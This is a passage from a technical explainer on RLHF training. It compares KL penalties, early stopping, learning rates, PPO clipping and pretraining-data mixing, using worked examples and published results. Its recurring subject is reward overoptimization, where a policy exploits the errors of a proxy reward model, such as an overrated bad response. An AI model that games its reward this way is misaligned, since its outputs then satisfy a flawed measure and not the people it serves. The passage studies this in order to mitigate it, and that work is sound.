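They tested the method on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The comparison included GRPO, a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others, so it doesn't need a value function. None of the runs had an explicit KL penalty. The results below are averages over five random seeds, with gold reward measured as the improvement over the starting policy.

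| Method | Highest gold reward | KL divergence at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Wang and colleagues' correction | 1.43 | 32 |

This comparison can distinguish a better frontier from a better stopping point. The PPO figure is the highest gold reward that PPO reached, so no checkpoint from the PPO runs could match 1.43 on average. The corrected reward therefore appears to have produced a gain that stopping PPO earlier could not, which nobody has clearly shown for a KL penalty. However, the comparison included no PPO run with a KL penalty, so it does not test the penalty directly.

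The ensembles and BSPO did worse than plain PPO here, although both had looked better in their advocates' experiments. Part of the reason may be that this table gives each method's best point, while Coste and colleagues emphasised results at the end of training, which favour ensembles because they decline less. The models also differed. In addition, new methods tend to do best in their inventors' own tests, which is a reason for some caution about the 1.43 too.

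Wang and colleagues still use KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Their method allows for larger errors in the proxy reward as that distance grows, but does not penalize the distance directly.

### Practical differences if the frontier is the same

Even if a penalty and early stopping lead to equally good policies, early stopping generally needs less computation. An unpenalised policy reaches a given divergence in fewer steps, and Lambert notes that a higher penalty can mean a longer run. A single unpenalised run also passes through every divergence up to its final one, so a developer can study that whole range from its saved checkpoints, whereas varying β takes a separate run for each value. The savings are smaller if the developer has to pay people to rate many checkpoints.

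A KL penalty makes the length of training less critical. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, training for twice the ideal number of steps produces four times the ideal divergence, which by their formula loses 39% of the peak gain. A run whose divergence has levelled off can continue much longer without harm, provided β is large enough for the divergence to level off near the ideal value. Gao and colleagues saw levelling off only with their higher penalties.

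β does not have to stay constant, either. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lowering it from one round of training to the next worked notably better than a fixed value, though not as well as periodically updating the reference policy.

Both early stopping and a KL penalty require a measure of true quality. The proxy reward keeps rising after true quality peaks, so developers can't use it to choose when to stop or which β is best. Early stopping needs human ratings or another gold measure at several checkpoints, while tuning β needs the same measure at the end of several runs. Many developers will want to combine the two, using a small penalty to slow the policy's movement and saving checkpoints in case it still goes too far. OpenAI used both with InstructGPT.

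## Why would a penalty and a stopping time give the same result?

For an idealised training method, a KL penalty and early stopping produce exactly the same policy, and therefore the same gold reward. Both reweight the reference policy by an exponential function of the proxy reward. The strength of the reweighting depends on β for the penalty and on the length of the run for early stopping. PPO only approximates this method, so the two policies match less closely in practice.

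### The best policy under a penalty

Take a single prompt and treat each complete response y as one choice with proxy reward r(y). Leaving out the pretraining term, training maximises the policy's average of

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Now define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

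β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

One extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β). With β = 2 the factor is 1.65, which produces the 0.62 in the two-response example from the first section. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02 it is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

The policy that is optimal under a KL penalty also has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence or less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves this equivalence between a penalty and a limit on divergence.

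### Training with no penalty

An ordinary gradient step measures its size by how far it moves the policy's parameters. A natural policy gradient step measures it by how far the probabilities move. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for every response, this amounts to mirror ascent. Each step picks the policy π that maximises

η · (average reward under π) − KL(π ‖ π_k)

where π_k is the current policy and η is the step size. This is the penalised objective again, with π_k as the reference policy and 1/η in place of β, so the same closed form gives the next policy: multiply each π_k(y) by exp(η · r(y)) and rescale. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) has the update with the advantage (how much better a response is than the policy's average) in place of the reward. The average is the same for every response, so it cancels in the rescaling. Researchers in online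 learning know the rule as multiplicative weights, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) points out.

The exponents add up from step to step. After t steps from the reference policy, each response has a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp( ηt · r(y) )

which is the penalised optimum for β = 1/(ηt). Doubling the length of the run has the same effect as halving β.

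*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the continuous-time version for problems with many states and actions. After training for any time t without a penalty, the policy is the optimum for a penalty of strength 1/t. The proof relies on the average reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action. The gradient is therefore the same throughout the run, and its effect accumulates with time. The paper also shows that, over unlimited time, training without a penalty converges to the reward-maximising policy closest to the starting one, so the starting policy still influences the result.

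### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2. C is a rare, bad response that the reward model scores far too highly.

| ηt | Matching β | Share of A, B and C | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
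| 0 | Infinite | 60.0%, 39.9%, 0.1% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.2%, 63.6%, 1.2% | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 24.2%, 72.2%, 3.6% | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 15.2%, 74.6%, 10.2% | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.6%, 47.9%, 48.5% | 2.98 | 1.93 | −0.49 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from A to B, and both rewards rise. But the ratio of C's probability to B's grows by a factor of e² for each unit of ηt, and by ηt = 3 C is more likely than B. In general, gold reward rises as long as the two rewards are positively correlated across the current policy's responses. Here the correlation turns negative at about ηt = 1.4, when C has become common enough to reverse it.

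Tuning β and tuning the stopping time let a developer choose from the same set of policies. The best policy in that set scores about 0.65, although always answering B would score 1.

The theory also fits some patterns in real runs. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting then raises the average proxy reward by ηtσ² and produces a KL divergence of (ηt)²σ²/2. Divergence should therefore grow with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues found without a penalty. Proxy reward should rise with the square root of divergence, which they roughly observed. Halving β should quadruple the divergence, which is close to the fivefold increase in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments.

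### The parallel in regression

Statisticians knew of a similar relationship long before RLHF. Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Early stopping runs gradient descent on the squared error alone, starting with every coefficient at zero and stopping at time t. Applied mathematicians were already using this method in the 1970s.

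Ridge regression and early stopping both shrink the ordinary least-squares solution towards zero, and shrink it most in directions where the data vary little. In a direction with variance s, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the solution and early stopping keeps 1 − e^(−ts). With λ = 1/t and ts = 1, these fractions are 50% and 63%. The two methods give close results, but no choice of λ makes them agree in every direction.

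*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares the risk of early stopping and ridge regression, where risk is the expected squared error of the estimated coefficients. It proves that stopping at any time t gives at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with λ = 1/t, whatever the true coefficients are. If both methods are tuned as well as possible, and the risk is averaged over true coefficients with no preferred direction, early stopping has between 1 and 1.22 times the risk of ridge regression. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 variables, ridge regression's advantage was only 0.4%.

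Pairing the two methods by the overall size of their coefficients, instead of by λ = 1/t, reduced the largest difference in risk anywhere along the path from about 22% to 0.5%. This supports comparing RLHF runs at equal KL divergence, since the distance a model had moved was a better basis for comparison than its training time.

In regression, the match is only approximate because the gradient of the squared error changes as the fit improves, whereas the average reward has a constant gradient. The comparison is also limited because Ali and colleagues studied random noise in the data, while a reward model can be wrong in a consistent direction.

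### Where real training departs from the theory

If PPO followed the ideal path, runs with and without a penalty would have equal proxy rewards at equal divergence, but Gao and colleagues found higher proxy rewards with a penalty. The ideal path has the highest possible proxy reward at each divergence, so their unpenalised runs must have fallen below it. The theory makes the overlap in gold reward less surprising but cannot fully explain it.

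One cause is the type of gradient. PPO builds on REINFORCE, which follows the ordinary policy gradient and so changes a response's score in proportion to its current probability. In the three-response example, B's score would at first rise about 90 times as fast as C's, although C has the higher proxy reward. With very small steps, the policy moves almost entirely to B, C becomes rarer than it was at the start, and gold reward climbs above 0.99. C takes over only after thousands of units of training time. Early stopping would easily beat a penalty here, because a penalised run trained to its optimum cannot exceed about 0.65. If C's gold reward were also 3, the penalty would do better, because the unpenalised run would stay near a reward of 1 for most of that time.

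Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that such stalls can be extreme. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE makes that response exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens with exact gradients and a separate score for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can be the cause. Any KL penalty to the starting model that is weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to prevent the collapse.

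Language models add further departures:

- **Shared parameters.** The closed form treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that improves one answer also changes others, and the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy for every prompt at once.
- **Sampling noise.** The ideal update adjusts every possible response, while PPO learns only from those it samples. InstructGPT saw the average prompt about eight times, so a response with a probability of 0.001 would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing for that prompt, if its probability had stayed the same.
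- **Clipping.** With η = 0.1, the first ideal step multiplies C's probability by 1.30 and B's by 1.06. If each response were a single token, a clip ratio of 0.2 would limit C's growth but not B's, so clipping holds back the responses that should grow fastest.
- **Run length.** The closed form describes a penalised run that has reached its optimum. With a weak penalty, training may end long before that, so the final policy depends on the number of steps as well as on β. The extra steps that a strong penalty requires also bring more sampling noise and more side effects from shared parameters.

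*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also treats PPO as only an approximation to the closed-form optimum. The learning rate affects how good the approximation is, which may be one reason the empirical match is sensitive to hyperparameters.

Experiments with reference resets show a similar departure. A reset replaces the reference policy with the current one partway through training. Because the exponents add, k rounds with a penalty of β should give the same policy as one round with β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports tests in which this prediction held for proxy reward, but true reward was higher with resets. The paper suggests this is because resets steer training towards policies whose reward changes little under small changes to the parameters, where the reward model tends to be more accurate.

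### When reward errors have heavy tails

The closed form requires Z to be finite. If extremely high proxy rewards are not rare enough under the reference policy, Z is infinite for every β, so there is no optimal penalised policy and the first step of mirror ascent is undefined. Even a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference may then be unsafe.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed proxy rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. The paper's central theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean. Then, for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. If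 the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy need not be better than the reference policy.

Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³. Rewards above 100 occur once in a million responses. Making them occur 1% of the time adds at least one point to the average and requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Rewards above 10,000 occur once in 10¹² responses. Raising that to once in 10,000 also adds at least one point, but requires only about 0.002 nats. The divergence needed for the same gain keeps shrinking further into the tail. With normally distributed rewards, by contrast, Aouad and colleagues' limit of σ√(2K) allows a gain of only about 0.06 standard deviations for 0.002 nats.

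Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that true quality and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and that true quality has no upper limit.

They did not find clear evidence of heavy tails in real reward models. They tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on up to 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and ran the larger one on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the rewards looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing dangerous either. If the chat model produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible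 text, so rare extreme rewards may still exist.

For today's reward models, dependence between error and quality seems more pressing. Independent, light-tailed errors cannot explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is that responses with large errors also tend to be bad. Response C in the three-response example is one of these, and it causes a decline even though no reward in that example exceeds 3.

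The theorem also shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the problem, but may introduce new errors if some outputs deserve very high rewards.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a rule that stops training before true reward can fall. The paper represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. For a single prompt, this is the list of response probabilities. A reward function is a direction in the space of these frequencies, and the angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions differ.

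The developer must supply θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy reward vector)

Training at first moves roughly in the proxy's direction, then turns away when it reaches a boundary, for instance because some action's probability has fallen to zero. If θ is 20 degrees, the rule halts training when the next step would point more than 70 degrees away from the proxy, because such a step would lower at least one of the reward functions that could be the true one. If the gain per unit of distance falls steadily, this stopping point also gives the best worst-case result of any point in the run.

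Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grid worlds. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

Such losses support the complaint that the rule stops too early to be useful. Suppose a game character earns proxy reward for moving right, and the first obstacle is a pit. A player pressing buttons at random rarely gets that far. Early training therefore makes falling into the pit more likely, and later training teaches the character to jump over it. If the true reward might be for falling in, a cautious rule has to stop training before the character learns to jump. A small θ avoids this by excluding such perverse rewards, and the losses were smaller when θ was small.

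The three-response example shows how restrictive the rule can be. The angle between its proxy and gold rewards is about 142 degrees, because the calculation gives C as much weight as B, however rare C is. Above 90 degrees, no step is safe for every possible true reward, so a developer who knew the angle and followed the rule could not train at all, even though training would have raised gold reward from 0.40 to 0.65 before it declined.

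The guarantee doesn't hold if θ is too small, so developers need a reliable estimate of θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the reward model's training data, or measuring θ directly with expert judgements of true reward. Applying the rule to a language model would also require estimating distances across an enormous number of possible responses.

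## What do training length and learning rate change?

In the idealised training of the previous section, the learning rate and the number of steps matter only through their product, and neither shifts the frontier. But in real training, too high a learning rate makes the run break down and produces a worse policy than a lower rate would. Among learning rates that do work, there is too little evidence to say whether the choice affects anything except speed.

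### How far a run travels

Doubling the length of a run without a KL penalty roughly quadruples its KL divergence, consistent with the growth that Gao and colleagues measured. Small changes to a policy generally follow this pattern. Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability, and their proxy rewards are 1 and 0. Raising the probability of the better response to 0.51 adds 0.01 to the average reward and produces a divergence of 0.0002 nats. Raising it to 0.52 doubles the reward gain but quadruples the divergence, to 0.0008 nats. If every update moves the policy by a similar amount in a similar direction, reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, and divergence grows with the square of that number.

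*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a matching pattern in Anthropic's models, where reward rose roughly with the square root of KL divergence. The researchers concluded that most of their training made small changes to the policy.

The next table shows what to expect if the learning rate affects only speed. It assumes a run that reaches 4 nats after 1,000 steps, and it uses the earlier gold reward formula with a = 0.6 and b = 0.25.

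| Steps at the original learning rate | Steps at twice that rate | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 16 | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 64 | 0.64 |

Both runs follow the same curve, but after 2,000 steps the slower one is near its peak and the faster one has lost more than a third of its gain. Comparing learning rates after a fixed number of steps can therefore make one look much better than another when the runs differ only in how far along the curve they are.

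Step counts don't transfer well between models. Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence than their 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

A KL penalty can also stop almost all growth in KL divergence. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with ordinary PPO and β = 0.15. Its KL divergence averaged 0.0041 over the first 1,000 steps and 0.0052 between steps 5,000 and 6,000. If it had grown with the square of the number of steps, the average would have risen about 90-fold. The figures are so low that they are probably per token.

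### Doubling the number of episodes

OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with PPO-ptx for 512,000 episodes instead of the usual 256,000, using three random seeds. The model started out better than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuADv2. Its scores on both fell during training until they were slightly below GPT-3's, even though every update included pretraining text.

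The team did not find it helpful to train this model for more than 256,000 episodes, so the extra training somewhat reduced its reading ability without a useful gain. They left open whether a larger model or a wider range of prompts would change this. The prompts are a plausible limit, because a run of 512,000 episodes uses each of the 31,000 prompts about 16 times.

This experiment shows that longer training can still do damage with PPO-ptx, but it can't distinguish the effect of how far the policy moved from the effect of the number of updates. That would require a second run that reached the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

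The number of episodes also does not fully measure training length, because it does not determine the number of updates. Splitting each batch into 16 parts instead of OpenAI's usual eight doubles the number of updates from the same episodes. The team found 16 parts slightly better, but used eight because that used the hardware more efficiently.

Longer training can help when a penalty limits how far the policy moves. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, with reference resets during training. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. The gradient did not shrink much until the proxy reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. Stopping as soon as the proxy reward levelled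 off would have missed this improvement.

With resets, this model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time according to the gold reward model, compared with 62.2% for a standard KL penalty with a tuned β. A 2.8-billion-parameter model without resets scored 68.5%. One of the four models tested did about equally well either way (82.0% with resets and 82.5% without). Resets also move the reference policy, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of longer training. It does suggest that extra steps are not always harmful, and that their effect depends on whether they move the policy further away.

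### When the learning rate is too high

For the InstructGPT models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, OpenAI tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. When PPO was used without pretraining text, training broke down in every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, which is the upper half of the range on a logarithmic scale. For the 175-billion-parameter model, OpenAI tried only two rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶, because of computing costs.

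PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate, possibly in part because OpenAI used Adam, which rescales gradients so that the learning rate largely determines the size of each update. Adding a large gradient from pretraining text then leaves a smaller share of each update for the reward, which is similar to lowering the learning rate for the reinforcement learning part alone. The InstructGPT team did not test this explanation.

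Chen and colleagues studied the early stages of such failures by repeating the first 500 updates at three learning rates above their usual 3 × 10⁻⁶. They compared ordinary PPO, which uses one score for the whole response, with methods that divide the score among sentences or tokens. Their own method, S2T-RLHF, divides it first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence.

| Learning rate | KL divergence | Reward and stability |
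|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Drifted upwards with token-level scores; stayed low with ordinary PPO | Token-level scores gave noisier training, but nothing collapsed |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Grew quickly with token-level scores; ordinary PPO kept it under control | Rewards varied more with token-level scores |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Grew fastest with token-level scores; ordinary PPO and sentence-level scores kept it lowest | In a separate run, two existing token-level methods collapsed |

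In the run that collapsed, KL divergence kept rising while the training reward fluctuated, fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. With one of the two methods, KL divergence also began to spike after about 450 steps. S2T-RLHF avoided the collapse at the same learning rate.

This collapse differs from overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising. Here the policy moved further from the reference policy and lost proxy reward, which left it worse than earlier checkpoints. Changing the stopping point cannot rescue a run that collapses before it produces a useful policy. The experiment is weaker evidence about less extreme learning rates because it did not track gold reward during training.

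The highest usable learning rate also depends on the rest of the setup. Ordinary PPO did not fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ in Chen and colleagues' tests, but plain PPO failed at that rate in OpenAI's. Chen and colleagues used a stronger KL penalty and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Higher learning rates have drawbacks even when training doesn't collapse. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that in PPO runs on reasoning tasks, a higher learning rate raised accuracy sooner but made it fluctuate more. The policy's range of answers also narrowed earlier, which leaves it fewer alternatives to learn from.

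### PPO's built-in restraint

The learning rate is not the only control on the size of each update, because PPO also clips changes. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled the batch. With a clip ratio of 0.2, PPO maximises the smaller of these two quantities:

ρ · advantage

clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · advantage

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. If the advantage is 2, the objective is 2.2 at a ratio of 1.1 and 2.4 at a ratio of 1.2. It stays at 2.4 for any higher ratio, so making the token even more likely doesn't increase the objective.

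Clipping compares the policy only with the version that produced the current batch, so changes can accumulate across batches. A token whose probability rises by 20% per batch becomes ten times as likely after 13 batches, and InstructGPT trained on 500. Clipping is not a strict limit within a batch either. It has no effect on the first update, because the policy has not changed since it produced the responses and every ratio is exactly 1. Later updates can push a token past the limit indirectly, because all tokens share the same weights.

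Gao and colleagues could not explain why this restraint, which slows the growth of KL divergence, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. Clipping may mainly hold back overrated responses whose probability is rising fast, such as C in the previous section's three-response example, whereas a KL penalty doesn't limit how fast a response's probability rises. This is a guess, and testing it would require tracking which responses PPO clips and whether the reward model overrates them.

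Clipping is not enough to prevent overoptimization. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses. They tried clip ratios as low as 0.0001, but each update still changed the policy more than the last, and the model eventually overoptimized. If that clip ratio had been a strict limit, 500 batches could have raised a token's probability by only about 5%, so the policy must have changed mostly in ways that clipping does not prevent.

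A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, so it increasingly favours moving back. The entropy bonus can instead reward further movement, because it is larger for responses to which the policy assigns low probability.

Another approach, DAR, penalises distance from both the reference policy and the current one. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that DAR achieved higher reward at lower KL divergence than its competitors. However, DAR's KL figure is a weighted mix of the two distances. With equal weights, a policy 10 nats from the reference policy and 0.1 nats from the current one would score about 5. Some of DAR's apparent advantage may therefore come from how the comparison measures distance.

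### Does a workable learning rate shift the frontier?

Çağatan and Akgün's results appear to suggest that a low learning rate produces better policies. At 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes quickly overoptimized, whatever the size of the entropy bonus. At 10⁻⁷, training was stable for the smallest and largest models. The smallest also produced better summaries than the SFT model, and did about as well without an entropy bonus as with one.

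But if the learning rate affects only speed, cutting it to a tenth leaves a run with about a hundredth of the KL divergence after the same number of steps, so the slower runs may have ended before their quality started to fall. The 2.8-billion-parameter model is harder to explain this way, because it overoptimized even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and at KL divergences similar to those the other two models reached without overoptimizing. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size hardly changed the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so chance could account for the middle-sized model's odd result.

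In theory, lower learning rates should help a little. PPO learns from a limited sample of responses, so each update combines a useful change with random error. The useful changes add up, while the errors partly cancel. At half the learning rate, a run needs twice as many updates to make the same total useful change, but each error adds only a quarter as much KL divergence, so the total from errors is halved. If errors accounted for 4 of a run's 14 nats of KL, the slower run would achieve the same gain with 12. This calculation assumes small steps and independent errors.

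A higher learning rate might also have the opposite effect, steering the policy towards responses that the reward model scores accurately, provided training remains stable. Gradient descent has a mild tendency to settle where the gradient is small, and larger steps strengthen this tendency. The experiments with reference resets linked small gradients to more accurate reward models.

None of these experiments shows which effect is larger. Chen and colleagues tracked KL divergence and reward at several learning rates, but not gold reward. Brown and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence but varied only the penalty. Gao and colleagues mostly kept PPO's default settings and warned that other settings might produce different trends. A decisive experiment would plot gold reward against KL divergence at several learning rates, with enough random seeds to tell a real shift from noise.

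A developer who is already trying several learning rates can run a rough version of this test by saving checkpoints from each run, picking checkpoints with similar KL divergence, and asking people to compare the checkpoints' answers. If people rate the answers about equally, the developer can choose the learning rate based on stability and cost.

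## Why does mixing in pretraining data restore abilities that a KL penalty does not?

The most likely explanation is that the two terms act on different text. A KL penalty measures how far the policy's answers to the training prompts have moved, so it hardly constrains how the model handles a French sentence or a reading test. The pretraining term trains the model on ordinary text at every update. In OpenAI's experiments, it recovered most of the benchmark performance lost with plain PPO while reducing reward only slightly, which no value of the KL coefficient β that the team tried could do.

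### The size of the tax

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with the models they trained from it on public benchmarks. Each SQuADv2 question is about a given paragraph, which may not contain the answer. DROP requires simple reasoning over a passage, such as finding the second-largest age group in a list of percentages. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of a short description.

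The next table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models in the few-shot setting, where each prompt includes worked examples. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a human translation. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | All |
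| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 | All, with a further gain |

Plain PPO lowered the model's translation score by a third and its SQuADv2 score by a quarter. The largest model lost the most on SQuADv2, DROP and translation, both in points and as a share of GPT-3's score. On SQuADv2, for example, PPO lowered the scores of the models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters by 11, 10 and 18 points. Model size may not be the cause, because the learning rates also differed.

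Some scores rose. For example, accuracy on RTE, which tests whether a passage supports a conclusion, was 0.614 for GPT-3, 0.711 with PPO and 0.765 with PPO-ptx.

The recovery looks much worse without worked examples. On zero-shot DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23, so the pretraining term recovered only 15% of the loss. Reinforcement learning may not be the main culprit, since a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning scored 15.79. (That model made 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the copy that went on to PPO made two, so 15.79 is not PPO's starting score.)

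With worked examples, the same SFT model scored 35.85 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3. It could evidently still reason about the passages, so its low zero-shot score probably reflects how it phrased its answers. For example, if the correct answer is "25 to 44", the reply "The age group 25 to 44 had the second most people" is also right, but only three of its eleven words match. Its F1 would be about 43 if every word counts. Demonstrations written for customers would encourage such full sentences, while worked examples show the model that shorter answers are expected. This explanation is an inference, and it does not account for plain PPO's scores, which stayed low even with examples. Few-shot losses are therefore better evidence of lost ability than zero-shot losses.

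### Raising γ and raising β

The InstructGPT team tried two ways to restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, both with the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The first was to vary the pretraining coefficient γ. When γ was 20 or more, both scores recovered, and the reward on validation prompts fell only slightly. The team chose 27.8, which seemed to work at all three model sizes. Labellers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value.

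In the other set they turned the pretraining term off and raised β instead. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the default, the scores did not fully recover, and the validation reward fell sharply. (People also gave poor ratings to models trained at β = 2 with pretraining text.)

This result is surprising because a strong penalty should keep the policy close to the reference policy and so preserve its abilities. Earlier damage from supervised fine-tuning does not seem to explain it. Staying close to the SFT model would preserve such damage, but the team used the original GPT-3 as the reference policy in these runs, and they report similar results with the SFT model. The starting model also seems to have kept its abilities, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model began with better scores than GPT-3 on both tests in the run that doubled the number of episodes. That run included pretraining text,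 but it presumably started from the same model.

With those explanations weakened, the most plausible one left is that the penalty does not constrain behaviour on text unlike the training prompts. However, the team tuned γ on the same two benchmarks they used to show the recovery, so the gains on HellaSwag and translation are more independent evidence. They also plotted scores against each coefficient, not against KL divergence, so the runs cannot show which term preserves more ability at equal divergence. The runs do show that adding the pretraining term gives a better trade-off between validation reward and benchmark scores than strengthening the penalty does.

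### What each term constrains

A French sentence that never appears among the training prompts contributes nothing to the KL penalty. The model's translation of it can still change, because the model uses the same weights for every input.

Suppose a model has only two weights, w and v, both starting at 0. It chooses between two answers to a customer's prompt, and the log-odds of the better answer are w + v. It also translates a French sentence, and the log-odds of the correct translation are ln 9 − 3w, so it initially translates correctly 90% of the time. Raising either weight improves the log-odds of the better answer equally, but raising w also makes the correct translation less likely.

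| Training | w | v | Chance of the better answer | KL divergence on the customer's prompt (nats) | Chance of a correct translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 90% |
| Reward only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.03 | 81% |
| Reward with pretraining text | 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 90% |

Training on the reward alone raises w and v equally, since nothing distinguishes them. A KL penalty depends only on their sum, so it cannot favour v over w. It slows both weights, which protects translation but lowers the reward. The penalty would be zero even for w = 0.5 and v = −0.5, which leaves the customer's answers unchanged but cuts translation to 67%. Pretraining text that contains French sentences with their translations holds w near 0 and leaves v free to rise, so the model can learn the better answer without forgetting how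 to translate.

The penalty also discourages changes to the responses that training is supposed to change. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows formally that if the reference policy sometimes answers wrongly, the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty is strictly less accurate than it could be.

The example makes the penalty look more effective than it is in practice, because there a large enough β would hold both weights at 0 and preserve translation completely. The real model at β = 2 lost reward and still scored below GPT-3. Sampling noise may be part of the reason. PPO estimates the penalty from the responses it samples, so a large β makes the updates noisier, and the noise can move the weights in directions that the penalty does not oppose. The InstructGPT team did not test this.

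### A KL divergence on other text

The pretraining term is closely related to a KL penalty. The average log-probability that the policy gives to pretraining text equals

−H − KL(text ‖ π)

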